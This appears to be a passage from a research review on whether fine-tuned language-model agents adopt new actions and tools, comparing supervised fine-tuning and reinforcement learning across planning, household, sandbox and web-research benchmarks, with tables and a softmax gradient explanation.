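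This version scored zero in the unseen domains, even though its training required it to read the action names from the prompt every time. It had probably learned to recognize the structure of the ten training domains despite the changing labels, which did not help it in a new domain.

Belcamino and colleagues also applied RL to a model that had already gone through one round of SFT. The model proposed three plans per problem, and a checking program scored each one: 1 point for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan that broke an action's conditions. After this training, 78.1 percent of plans were valid in the trained domains and, again, none were valid in the unseen ones. All of these figures come from single training runs.

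An earlier experiment with a larger model gave mostly similar results. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 on eight planning domains described in ordinary English. The model produced valid plans for 99.3 percent of problems whose solutions were of lengths seen in training and 34.8 percent of those with longer solutions. It produced no valid plans in two unseen domains.

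It also produced none when Huang and colleagues took two of the trained domains and gave everything misleading names. Unlike Belcamino and colleagues' version, this model had not been trained on renamed problems. It often ignored the prompt and repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains, which is much closer to what happened in Plancraft.

Varying the training data helped the model to use new actions legally. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the order of the action descriptions and other statements during training, the share of executable plans in the unseen domains, those in which each action is allowed when its turn comes, rose from 20.1 to 75.5 percent. When they also had the model write out the conditions and effects of each action, all of its plans were executable, but none was valid, because none reached the goal. Using a new action legally is evidently a separate skill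 from using it to reach a goal.

The exception was a model further trained with RL on some of the longer problems, which produced valid plans for 12.5 percent of problems in the unseen domains. But when Huang and colleagues applied RL to a version that had learned to mark its own mistakes, the rate stayed at zero.

### Agents trained on ALFWorld

Planning problems require a complete plan in advance, whereas the agents compared in *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) act step by step and receive feedback. Agent-FLAN was trained on 34,440 trajectories, some from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. AgentGym's training data covers many environments, including ALFWorld and two of the other test environments. Fu and colleagues' own agent, also called AgentRefine, learned from invented environments in which the agent makes mistakes and corrects them. The table gives success rates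 in percent, with an asterisk where the agent had trained in the same environment (held-in). SciWorld is another name for ScienceWorld.

| Environment | Test tasks | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 22.4 | 67.2* | 61.9* | 44.8 |
| BabyAI | 112 | 45.5 | 25.0 | 47.3* | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 90 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 18.9* | 14.4 |
| PDDL | 60 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 16.6 |
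| Jericho | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

If the Instruct column shows performance before fine-tuning and the Agent-FLAN column shows performance after it, fine-tuning tripled success on ALFWorld but cut it from 7.8 to 1.1 percent on SciWorld. The SciWorld rates represent only seven tasks and one task, so they are limited evidence. Partial credit makes the gap more convincing, since the Instruct model completed 41.1 percent of the intermediate goals and Agent-FLAN completed 10.9 percent.

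The larger problem is that Agent-FLAN was probably not fine-tuned from the Instruct model. Fu and colleagues write that they used the base version of Llama 3 for most of their experiments. A base model has only learned to continue text, whereas the Instruct version was also trained extensively to follow instructions, and Fu and colleagues credit that training for its strong scores. If Agent-FLAN started from the base model, it may never have had the abilities it seems to have lost. In that case, the table compares two ways of training a base model and doesn't measure forgetting.

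In a cleaner comparison, Fu and colleagues removed the ALFWorld trajectories from Agent-FLAN's data, 672 of 34,440 (about 2 percent), and trained it again. Success on ALFWorld fell from 67.2 to 1.5 percent. Nearly all of the gain on ALFWorld had therefore come from the ALFWorld examples, with almost none carrying over from the rest of the data. The same change raised success on BabyAI from 25.0 to 32.1 percent, an increase of eight tasks, so training on ALFWorld may have slightly hurt performance elsewhere.

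In one SciWorld attempt, Agent-FLAN tried to "go to" drawers and countertops, using commands and places carried over from ALFWorld that don't exist in SciWorld. In Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, it tried to enter a cell and failed. It then asked for a list of valid actions, received it, and tried the same command again.

The model could still produce some other actions. When Fu and colleagues sampled its outputs more randomly and gave it ten attempts at each SciWorld task, it solved 10 percent of the tasks at least once.

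### The same actions in different words

Fu and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned what ALFWorld's actions do or only how to write them. They kept the tasks the same but reworded the commands in both the instructions and the environment. The table gives success rates in percent after each change.

| Change | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
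| None | 22.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| "clean X using Y" for "clean X with Y" (likewise heat, cool) | 23.1 | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| "move to" for "go to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| "from Y take X" for "take X from Y" | 17.9 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and number | 17.9 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 |

Replacing "with" by "using" cost Agent-FLAN more than two thirds of its successes. Averaged over the four changes, it scored 38.2 percent, 29 points below its original result. The untuned Instruct model hardly reacted. (Fu and colleagues report an average that also includes a fifth "perturbation", but this is the retraining without ALFWorld data, which changes no wording at all.)

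Much of Agent-FLAN's advantage over the Instruct model on ALFWorld depended on the original commands, even though the prompt gave the new ones. But it still solved nearly twice as many tasks on average after the changes, so it must have learned something about the chores that didn't depend on the wording. Fu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the agents trained on ALFWorld simply memorized which action follows which observation.

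AgentRefine's steady performance when commands are reworded is also less impressive than it looks, because it had never trained on ALFWorld and so had no old wording to unlearn. The same is true of the Instruct model, as far as anyone knows. A fairer test of the method would be to train AgentRefine on some ALFWorld trajectories and then reword the commands.

### Whether reinforcement learning carries over better

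Nearly all of these failures followed SFT, and some researchers think SFT is the cause. Chu and colleagues stated this view in the title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The usual argument is that SFT pushes the model towards one particular set of answers, whereas RL rewards any attempt that works, so RL can build on what the model already does and disturb less of what it has learned.

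Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested how far RL's gains carry over. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online store, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft is a simpler crafting game than Plancraft, and BabyAI is a grid world. Here are the scores of the larger model, out of 100:

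| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untuned) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in the other four. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32. Results in the unseen environments varied widely. Training on SearchQA added 18 points on WebShop, probably because both require good search queries, while training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Across both models, the score fell in 12 of the 40 pairings of training and unseen environments.

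RL did rather little damage overall. This result is easier to interpret than Agent-FLAN's because the untuned models in the comparison are the ones RL training started from. But Xi and colleagues didn't train any models with SFT on the same environments, so they can't say whether SFT would have done worse. Comparing their BabyAI scores with Agent-FLAN's wouldn't answer this either, because the models, training data and scoring all differ.

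The planning experiments are more closely comparable, but their results differ. In unseen domains, RL raised Huang and colleagues' model from zero to 12.5 percent but left Belcamino and colleagues' much smaller model at zero. Both models underwent SFT before RL, so neither result shows what RL would do alone.

The main reply to Chu and colleagues is that SFT generalizes badly when its data is monotonous, and that more varied prompts and examples would fix much of the problem. The evidence above partly supports this. Huang and colleagues made far more plans executable in unseen domains just by shuffling sentences in the training data, but none of the plans in those domains were valid. AgentRefine, which also used SFT on about as many trajectories as Agent-FLAN, solved about 24 percent of the tasks in the four environments other than ALFWorld, against 12 percent for Agent-FLAN. However, the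 untuned Instruct model did about as well as AgentRefine, at 23 percent.

On this evidence, the choice between SFT and RL matters less than the slogan suggests. Neither method reliably produces large gains in a new environment, and results from SFT alone can vary a lot with the choice of training data.

### What changes along with the environment

A low score in a new environment is weak evidence that an agent can't use new actions, because the goals and observations change too. For example, Xi and colleagues attribute the drop on WebShop to information missing from the observations. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and WebShop doesn't. The agent had apparently come to depend on the list, and it often failed to produce valid actions without it. This could have happened even if the two environments had identical actions.

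In another of their examples, an agent trained on ALFWorld, which has no search engine, was moved to SearchQA. It searched, but it kept sending almost the same query and getting the same results until it failed. Judged by score alone, it would look like Plancraft's fine-tuned model, which hardly searched at all.

An agent moved to a new environment also loses its old actions. In SearchQA it has to search because it can do little else. When Dagan and colleagues added "search" to Plancraft, the familiar moves still worked, so the model could keep using them. Adding a tool to a working agent creates the same situation as in Plancraft, and an agent might handle one of these situations well and the other badly.

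To separate these effects, a study would have to keep the tasks and observations fixed, change only the available actions, and run the same test on the model before fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues came closest to this when they reworded the commands. But they replaced each old command with a new one that did exactly the same thing, so the agents never had to decide whether an additional action was worth using.

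## Tests that change the tools after training

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's tools after training but kept its tasks similar. They also ran each test on the model from before fine-tuning. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave three new tools to a research agent that Alibaba had trained and released.

### A directory with twelve tools

Lv and colleagues built a sandbox, a closed program that imitates real services, around a directory of places in Beijing. They replaced every name and phone number with random characters so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Each of the twelve tools turns one kind of information into another. The map tool takes a name and returns coordinates. Another tool turns coordinates into a phone number, and a third turns a phone number into a name. The rest return districts, categories, ticket prices and distances.

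For example, the agent finds the coordinates for a phone number by calling "caller_id_lookup" to get the name and then passing the name to "search_map_coordinates". Questions take one to six steps.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, on 6,050 examples and tested it on 880 questions about places missing from the training data. One version went through 800 steps of SFT, which changed all the weights, and another went through 280 steps of RL, with a reward based mostly on the final answer. With the tools unchanged, the untuned model answered 29.3 percent of the questions correctly, the SFT version 82.3 percent and the RL version 91.4 percent.

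Lv and colleagues report most results as a percentage change from the same model's score with unchanged tools. For example, the SFT version's fall from 82.3 to 40.8 percent is reported as −50.4, and the untuned model's fall from 29.3 to 20.6 percent as −29.8. This is a reasonable way to compare models with such different starting points, but it doesn't show that the SFT version still answers about twice as many questions correctly as the untuned model. The table gives plain accuracy in percent. The last change in it affects the lookups between names, coordinates and phone numbers, and all the others affect the tool for adult ticket prices.

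| Change after training | Untuned | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| New name with the same meaning | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| A "1" inserted in the name | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Random name | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Different discount in the description | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Description forbids the old use | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Error message names a substitute | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
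| Tool returns nothing, substitute available | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Lookups run in the reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

### Renamed tools

A renamed tool counts as a new action because its name never occurs in the fine-tuning data. When Lv and colleagues changed "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "fetch_grownup_price_using_name", the SFT version's score fell by less than four points. Similar name changes lowered it by less than one point for the distance tool and about seven points for the map tool. The model can evidently write calls it never saw in training, at least when the familiar call is no longer available.

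A smaller change did more harm than the full renaming. Inserting a "1" to make "get_1_adult_cost_by_name" lowered the SFT version's score by 15 points and the untuned model's by almost nothing. Perhaps the SFT version kept writing the old name because the new one looked so similar. About 17 percent of its calls were invalid, compared with 5 percent after the full renaming. But the similarity can't be the whole explanation, because equally small changes to the names of the distance and map tools made hardly any difference.

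In one failed attempt, the SFT version called a tool by its old name, "search_map_coordinates", which Lv and colleagues had changed to "search_for_map_coordinates". After receiving an error, it made up a pair of coordinates and used them to calculate a distance.

They call this reliance on memorized names "symbolic anchoring" and regard it as a weakness of SFT. Their test with random names doesn't support that very well. When a tool was renamed to something like "Tool_a2fb", the SFT version kept 73 to 83 percent of its original accuracy, depending on the tool, and the untuned model kept 74 to 79 percent, so SFT didn't clearly make the loss worse. The RL version kept at least 87 percent.

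### A familiar name with a new description

Symbolic anchoring is easier to see when a tool keeps its familiar name but the name's meaning changes. In this test, the description of "get_adult_cost_by_name" now restricts it to service fees, and a new tool returns ticket prices. An agent that reads the descriptions should switch to the new tool.

The SFT version often kept calling the old price tool. Lv and colleagues' measure of these calls, apparently a percentage of all calls, is 23.4 for the SFT version, 4.8 for the RL version and 1.6 for the untuned model. Accuracy fell by 50.4 percent for the SFT version and by 29.8 percent for both the RL version and the untuned model.

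The SFT version was much less accurate on the affected questions than it was overall. Judging by scores in related tests, about 370 of the 880 questions depend on the adult price tool. The SFT version lost about 365 correct answers, so it probably failed nearly all of these questions. The RL version lost about 240.

An agent can also read the new description and still misuse the tool. In one failed attempt, the distance tool is described as always returning the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing purposes. The model acknowledges this in its written reasoning, but then claims that the two places in the question have no recorded location, calls the tool, and gives the Beijing-Shanghai distance as its answer.

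The price tool was the worst case for SFT. When Lv and colleagues changed the map tool's description instead, the untuned model lost 35 percent of its accuracy and the SFT version lost 31 percent. With the distance tool, the untuned model lost 22 percent and the SFT version lost 37 percent. Fine-tuning made the model call all three old tools more often, but it increased the relative loss of accuracy only for the price and distance tools.

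Lv and colleagues also say that this kind of robustness declines as training continues. In the price test, however, the SFT model's loss shrank with training. It was 68 percent at the first checkpoint, after 200 steps, when the model was still learning the original task, and 50 percent by step 800. The RL version fits their description better, since its loss grew from 18 percent at step 40 to 30 percent at step 280.

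### When the environment names a substitute

In the redirection test, the familiar tool fails and returns an error message that names the tool to use instead. This message is much harder to miss than a tool description in a long prompt, because it arrives just before the agent's next decision.

Lv and colleagues score how quickly the agent switches tools. An agent that abandons the failed tool after one call scores 1, and one that never adapts evidently scores 0. For the distance tool, the untuned model scored 0.99, the SFT version 0.12 and the RL version 0.99. On the other two tools, the SFT version scored 0.32 and 0.19, again well below the untuned model. This is clear evidence that SFT weakened an ability the model already had, since the seven-billion-parameter model almost always followed a plain instruction to use another distance tool before SFT and rarely did afterwards.

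The loss of accuracy is less certain. Lv and colleagues' summary gives changes of −8.5 percent for the untuned model and −45.3 percent for the SFT version, but their detailed results don't match. Those results imply changes of −20.9 and −40.6 percent for the price tool, and −19.8 and −29.4 percent for the distance tool. For the map tool, the two models lost about the same proportion. The SFT version therefore lost more accuracy for two of the three tools, but the gap is smaller than the summary suggests.

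A related test keeps the tool but changes one of its settings. The distance tool requires a code called "mode", which was 2 during training. At test time, the environment replies that the mode has changed to 3. The RL version sends the same request with mode 3. The SFT version reports the change but then invents an explanation in which mode 3 makes one place a "sub-point" of the other. It next looks up the name that belongs to a phone number, which doesn't help.

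The RL version had some training on failed calls, because its environment returned basic error codes. The SFT examples came only from successful runs, in which every call worked. This difference in training data may matter as much as the difference in training method.

### A shortcut beside a familiar route

These tests all change a familiar tool. The closest match to Plancraft's "search" is a test by Lv and colleagues, which instead leaves the familiar tools working and adds better, composite tools that each do the work of two existing ones. For instance, to find a phone number from a name, the agent originally had to look up the coordinates and then use them to find the number. The new "get_tel_by_name" tool does this in one call.

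The old method evidently still worked, because the SFT version's accuracy and average number of calls hardly changed. The table shows how often each model called the new tool, probably as a percentage of all calls, though Lv and colleagues don't define the unit.

| Composite tool | Untuned | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to phone number | 6.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Coordinates to name | 27.7 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
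| Phone number to coordinates | 11.7 | 1.1 | 14.5 |

SFT reduced the use of these tools by a factor of 11 to 29. In Plancraft, searches fell by a factor of about 25. The two experiments used different models, tasks and forms of fine-tuning, so the similar reductions are good evidence that Plancraft's result was not specific to crafting or the search action.

The sandbox result is also relevant to whether Plancraft's model learned to ignore "search" from training prompts that listed it. Lv and colleagues kept the test variations out of the training data, so the composite tools should have been absent from the training prompts, but the SFT version still ignored them. Training on prompts that list an unused tool is therefore not necessary for this effect, though it could make the effect stronger.

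The SFT version lost almost no accuracy by ignoring the shortcuts. It answered between 80 and 82 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 82.3 percent without the new tools, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see no problem. The test is less demanding than Plancraft in this respect, because the model already knew a reliable two-step route and didn't need a shorter one, while the fine-tuned model in Plancraft had an obvious reason to look things up.

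The untuned model's call rates aren't ideal either. It made more than a quarter of its calls to the tool that converts coordinates to names, yet its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.3 to 26.9 percent, so many of those calls were probably useless. The tool that turns phone numbers into coordinates did help, raising its accuracy to 35.7 percent.

The RL version adopted the shortcuts selectively. It used the phone-to-coordinates tool more often than the untuned model did, but the coordinates-to-name tool less than a quarter as often. Its average number of calls per question fell from 2.68 to 2.49 with the most popular shortcut and didn't fall at all with the least popular one. Lv and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that it successfully abandoned the sequences it had learned.

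Another result suggests that the SFT version tends to ignore alternatives even when the original tool fails. In the tests with failing tools, Lv and colleagues also offered a substitute for the price tool, which provided information that many questions depended on. While the original tool worked, calls to the substitute stood at 13.7 for the untuned model, 1.1 for the SFT version and 4.5 for the RL version. When the original started returning nothing, the RL version's figure rose to 7.5, but the SFT version's stayed at 1.1.

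### Where reinforcement learning fell short

RL did better than SFT on most of the changes to tools, and much better at following a changed rule. During training, the adult price tool returned half the original price. When Lv and colleagues changed this to a tenth in the description, the RL version's accuracy stayed above 92 percent, while the SFT version's fell to 69 percent. In one example, the SFT version writes out the new rule and divides 18.8 by 0.1, but gets 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, the factor for child tickets in training, would give 94.

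RL's advantage nearly disappears, though, when a tool fails silently. When the price tool returned an empty reply with no error message, the RL version's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 50.0 percent, close to the SFT version's 45.8. The RL version lost about 364 correct answers, nearly as many as there are questions that seem to depend on that tool. RL had apparently taught the model to follow instructions about a failure more than to detect one without them.

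Reversing the order of the lookups defeated both training methods. In the original sandbox, a name leads to coordinates, coordinates lead to a phone number, and a phone number leads back to a name. In the reversed version, a name leads directly to a phone number, and the other lookups change direction too. The SFT version lost 52 percent of its accuracy, as did the RL version, while the untuned model lost 31 percent. According to Lv and colleagues, both trained versions often acted as if the old tools still existed. (Their summary lists much smaller losses for this test, but those figures match a different one, in which they moved the whole task to a medical setting.)

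The earlier SFT checkpoints did even worse on the reversed lookups, scoring between 13 and 17 percent. That is below the untuned model's 20 percent, although they answered at least twice as many ordinary questions as the untuned model did. This is one of the few tests in which training lowered the model's absolute score. The score then jumped from 15 to 40 percent between steps 600 and 800. Lv and colleagues don't explain the jump, and it is a reason not to read much into any single checkpoint.

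RL also had a weakness unrelated to tools. When Lv and colleagues surrounded each question with polite, irrelevant chatter, the RL version's accuracy fell to 61 percent, while the SFT version's fell only to 75 percent. Although the RL version noticed fatal errors more often, both versions usually answered questions they should have refused. The results support choosing RL where tools are likely to change, but they don't show that RL produces a generally adaptable agent.

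### Three visual tools for a released agent

Tongyi DeepResearch is an agent for long research tasks on the web. It has about 30 billion parameters, more than the other trained agents discussed so far, but it still takes little compute to run because it uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it with five tools: web search, web browsing, academic search, a Python interpreter and a file parser.

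Liu and colleagues added three more tools. One describes an image, another locates an object in it, and the third crops a region and searches the web for similar images. They tested the agent on 100 questions from VDR-Bench, a collection of research questions about images. They gave the same tools to two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The table shows the average number of tool calls per question, with totals and shares calculated from their counts.

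| Tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 Instruct | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 7.50 | 5.14 | 24.18 |
| All five original tools | 13.98 | 8.38 | 34.78 |
| Image description | 1.88 | 2.37 | 1.84 |
| Object position | 1.43 | 1.68 | 0.37 |
| Search with cropped image | 1.69 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| All three new tools | 5.00 | 5.07 | 2.99 |
| New tools' share of calls | 26% | 38% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues call this pattern behavioral inertia, meaning that an agent falls back on familiar tools and established ways of reasoning even though new tools are available. The small share is more striking because the prompt encourages the agent to use the new tools. For example, it describes image search as "your MOST POWERFUL tool" for identifying things when a verbal description isn't enough.

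However, the share exaggerates the difference. Tongyi made three calls to the new visual tools per question, 40 percent fewer than the five made by each of the other models. That drop is far smaller than the one for composite tools in the sandbox. The rest of the gap in share comes from Tongyi's 24 web searches per question. If it had used the original tools as often as Gemini did, those three calls would have made up about 18 percent of its total.

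Tongyi's reluctance also varied by tool. It asked for an image description almost as often as Gemini did, but used the object finder only about a quarter as often and the image search less than half as often. A text-only agent needs a description before it can do much with a question about an image. It can then turn the description into search terms and continue as usual. Tongyi made less use of the other two tools, which offer a different way to investigate the image.

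Counting calls also misses some of the behavior that Liu and colleagues have in mind, such as calling a new tool correctly but making little use of its results. In one failed attempt, Tongyi has to identify a character in a green hood, find the studio that made the game, and name a virtual reality game the studio released in 2017. It first tries the file parser, an old tool that can't read the image. It then locates the character and runs an image search, using both new tools correctly. Several of the results point to the online game EvoWorld.io, but Tongyi dismisses them as generic and searches the web for "green hood" and similar phrases instead.

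The new tools still helped Tongyi, whereas Plancraft's fine-tuned model gained almost nothing from "search". On a larger set of 500 VDR-Bench questions, Tongyi answered 16.6 percent correctly with the new tools, compared with a published score of 7.5 percent without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.8 percent with a different visual search tool, so Tongyi's lower use of the new tools didn't leave it far behind. Tongyi's scores on two sets of mainly text-based tasks fell by less than a point.

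### Which part of the training to blame

Liu and colleagues attribute Tongyi's inertia mainly to RL. They think the agent's behavior settled during RL with the original tools, so it rarely tried anything else. This explanation fits poorly with the sandbox results, where RL preserved much more use of new tools than SFT did.

Tongyi's training history doesn't settle the matter. According to the Tongyi DeepResearch Team's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B further on a large amount of material about planning, reasoning and tool use, including tool calls in many simulated environments. They mixed in some ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities. Next, they used SFT on successful research attempts by strong open models, then RL that rewarded correct final answers while the agent worked with the five tools.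 Finally, they averaged the weights of several variants.

Any of these stages could have contributed. SFT may have established a strong preference for the five tools that RL then did little to change. RL may also have strengthened the preference by rewarding long series of web searches, which often succeed on the difficult text questions that Tongyi trained on. The wide variety of tools in the earlier training evidently didn't prevent inertia but may have reduced it.

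The comparison with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct can't separate these possibilities. The two models come from the same family, but Tongyi was trained from the base version, not the Instruct version. The difference between them therefore reflects two separate courses of training and doesn't measure what Tongyi lost, whereas the sandbox measures losses within the same Qwen model. Some of Tongyi's preference for web search may also be sensible in an agent built for web research.

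### What developers' documentation adds

Companies that sell access to large models sometimes advise customers to use particular tools. This is indirect evidence that training on a tool still matters after release, even for models much larger than the ones in these experiments.

One example is "apply_patch", which OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses to edit files. The model lists the lines to remove and add in a special format, and software makes the changes. *Codex CLI Built-In Tool Surface* (2026), a reference guide to the agent, reports that OpenAI trained its models specifically on this format. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI tells developers to update their tools, including its own version of apply_patch, and calls this a major way to improve performance. The training might help explain why such an update would work, but neither document compares the format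 with an equally good one that the model had never seen, so any improvement could partly come from the quality of the tool itself.

Google's documentation describes a case closer to the problem of new actions. Many coding agents can use bash, a general command line that can read, search and change files. Developers often add their own tools for the same jobs, perhaps because their tools are safer or easier to monitor. In early 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* listed a separate version of the model for developers who combine bash with custom tools. This version is better at prioritizing custom tools such as "view_file" and "search_code".

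This implies that the standard version sometimes chose bash when developers wanted it to use their tools. As with the composite tools in the sandbox, the model could still complete the task the familiar way. Google also warns that the special version's quality may fluctuate on tasks that don't benefit from custom tools, so a stronger preference for them apparently has a drawback. But Google doesn't explain how it made this version or how often the standard one ignored custom tools, so we can't conclude from the page that training on bash caused the standard version to prefer it.

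### Comparing sandboxes with released agents

The sandbox gives better evidence about causes, because Lv and colleagues tested the same model before and after training and knew exactly which tools it had been trained on. They could also change a name, a description or an error message separately. Liu and colleagues tested only the finished Tongyi agent, so they could measure its tendencies but could not tell when they arose.

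However, results from a directory of random names are weak evidence of how much these habits matter in practice. The sandbox has twelve simple tools, and most questions have a short, fixed solution. Lv and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the sandbox's distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retraining both versions. They found the same general patterns, including the SFT version's failure to follow redirections. The artificial replies are therefore less likely to have caused the results, but the check covered only one tool.

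Tongyi's task was more realistic: it had to choose which of eight tools would help with an open-ended question, and it could miss the answer if it didn't use image search. Running the same visual questions on Tongyi's own checkpoints from before SFT, after SFT and after RL would show when its use of new tools began to fall. The public base model would be a poor substitute because it hasn't learned to work reliably as an agent.

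## Why an action absent from training stops being chosen

Training on expert plans can make an unused action rare even though nothing in the plans marks it as a mistake. This follows from how a language model turns scores into probabilities. The model's choices could shift this way without damage to its abilities, but other explanations also fit much of the evidence.

### The push on actions the expert never takes

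Suppose, for simplicity, that the model picks a whole action at once. It gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If the expert's action is $a^*$, the loss at this step is $-\log p(a^*)$, which equals $-z_{a^*} + \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Differentiating with respect to each score gives

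$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a} = p(a) - \mathbb{1}[a = a^*]$$

where the last term is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. Training moves each score against its gradient. The score of the expert's action rises, and every other score falls in proportion to that action's current probability.

In an invented example, a model chooses "move" with probability 0.55, "smelt" with 0.15, "think" with 0.20 and "search" with 0.10 before training. If the expert's next action is a move, the gradients are −0.45 for "move", 0.15 for "smelt", 0.20 for "think" and 0.10 for "search", so training raises the score of "move" and lowers the other three. A later example in which the expert smelts raises the score of "smelt" again, but no example raises the scores of "think" or "search", because the expert never uses them.

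An action's probability can rise even when its score falls. When the expert smelts, the score of "move" falls much further than that of "search", so a small training step makes "search" slightly more probable. This gain doesn't last, because the average gradient is $p(a) - q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the share of examples in which the expert takes action $a$. Training therefore settles only when the model's probabilities match the expert's shares, and the share for "search" is zero.

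Suppose training raises the scores of "move" and "smelt" by 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. This multiplies the softmax weight of each trained action by $e^5$, or about 148.

| Action (invented example) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| move | 0.55 | 0.783 |
| smelt | 0.15 | 0.214 |
| think | 0.20 | 0.0019 |
| search | 0.10 | 0.0010 |

An agent that searches with probability 0.10 at each step has an 88 percent chance of searching at least once in 20 steps. After training, that chance is about 2 percent. Even a rise of 3.6 would reduce "search" from one action in ten to about one in 250, roughly the drop that Dagan and colleagues measured in Plancraft.

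Training does not damage the search action in this example. "Think" is still twice as probable as "search", and if software blocked "move" and "smelt", the model would search a third of the time, as it would have before training. The gradient that lowers the probability of "search" also shrinks as the action becomes rarer. At a probability of 0.001 the gradient is only 0.001, so training never quite eliminates "search". If a plan did contain a search at that point, the gradient would be −0.999, about a thousand times as strong and in the opposite direction.

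RL can also make unused actions rarer, but in a different way. It lowers the probability of actions in failed attempts, which can cause what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls a "squeezing effect". When training penalizes an output that is already improbable, the most likely output becomes more likely and the others become less likely. Suppose the trained model in the table makes one of its rare searches, fails the task and receives a penalty for that search. The formula applies with its sign reversed, so every other action's score rises in proportion to that action's probability, and "move" gains the most. With a step size of 1, the probability of "think" falls from 0.0019 to 0.0010, even though the model didn't use it.

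### From training prompts to new prompts

The example assumes the scores are the same in every situation. In a real model they depend on the prompt, and a prompt that offers a search action may differ from every prompt in the training data. Training changes the scores for new prompts only indirectly, by changing weights that the model also uses to process them.

Ren and Sutherland described this indirect effect in a 2024 paper. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about chat models that refuse harmless requests, gives their formula for how one training step on prompt $x$ with target $y$ changes the log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$:

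$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the gradient on the scores from the previous section. $K$ measures how much a weight change that alters the scores for $x$ also alters the scores for $x'$, and $A$ converts the altered scores into log-probabilities. If $K$ is close to zero, training on $x$ hardly affects $x'$. If the model processes the two prompts similarly, $K$ is large and "search" becomes less likely for both.

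The mathematics alone therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned agent will avoid new actions. A model could learn to move and smelt when the prompt lists only those two actions, and still search when the prompt also lists "search". Or it could learn to move and smelt whatever the prompt lists. If the training prompts never mentioned "search", both rules fit the training data equally well, so whether the model uses "search" depends on how it generalizes.

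The model's earlier training probably has a large influence on this. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one prompt on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Plancraft prompts with and without "search" have the same goal, inventory format and most of the same instructions. The model may well process them similarly, but Dagan and colleagues didn't measure this.

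The formula applies directly to a single token, but real commands have several. Each Plancraft command begins with its name, so the model largely chooses between moving and searching at the start. Because the planner's actions never include a search, training can make the word "search" very improbable without directly lowering the probability of the words that would follow it. This is a reason to expect that the model could still complete a search command if given its first word.

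### Four explanations and their predictions

Lower probability with the ability intact is the simplest explanation, and it needs nothing beyond the arithmetic above.

Another possibility is that the model has learned to ignore the list of actions in its prompt. If the list never varies during training, the model can choose correctly from memory, so reading the list does nothing to reduce the loss. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that SFT on successful runs alone similarly teaches the model to carry on regardless of the feedback it receives.

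Fine-tuning may also have damaged general skills, such as following instructions or applying a recipe from a search result. In that case the model would have trouble using a new action even when it chose one. Finally, the model may not need to search, because it has learned the recipes from the plans.

These explanations predict different behavior in Plancraft:

| Explanation | If someone writes the word "search" for the model | When the model searches on its own |
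|---|---|---|
| Lower probability | It finishes the command and uses the recipe | Rarely, even when it needs the recipe |
| Ignored action list | It relies on what it already associates with the word, not on the description | Rarely, and rewording the description makes no difference |
| General forgetting | It writes a faulty command or misuses the recipe | Often badly |
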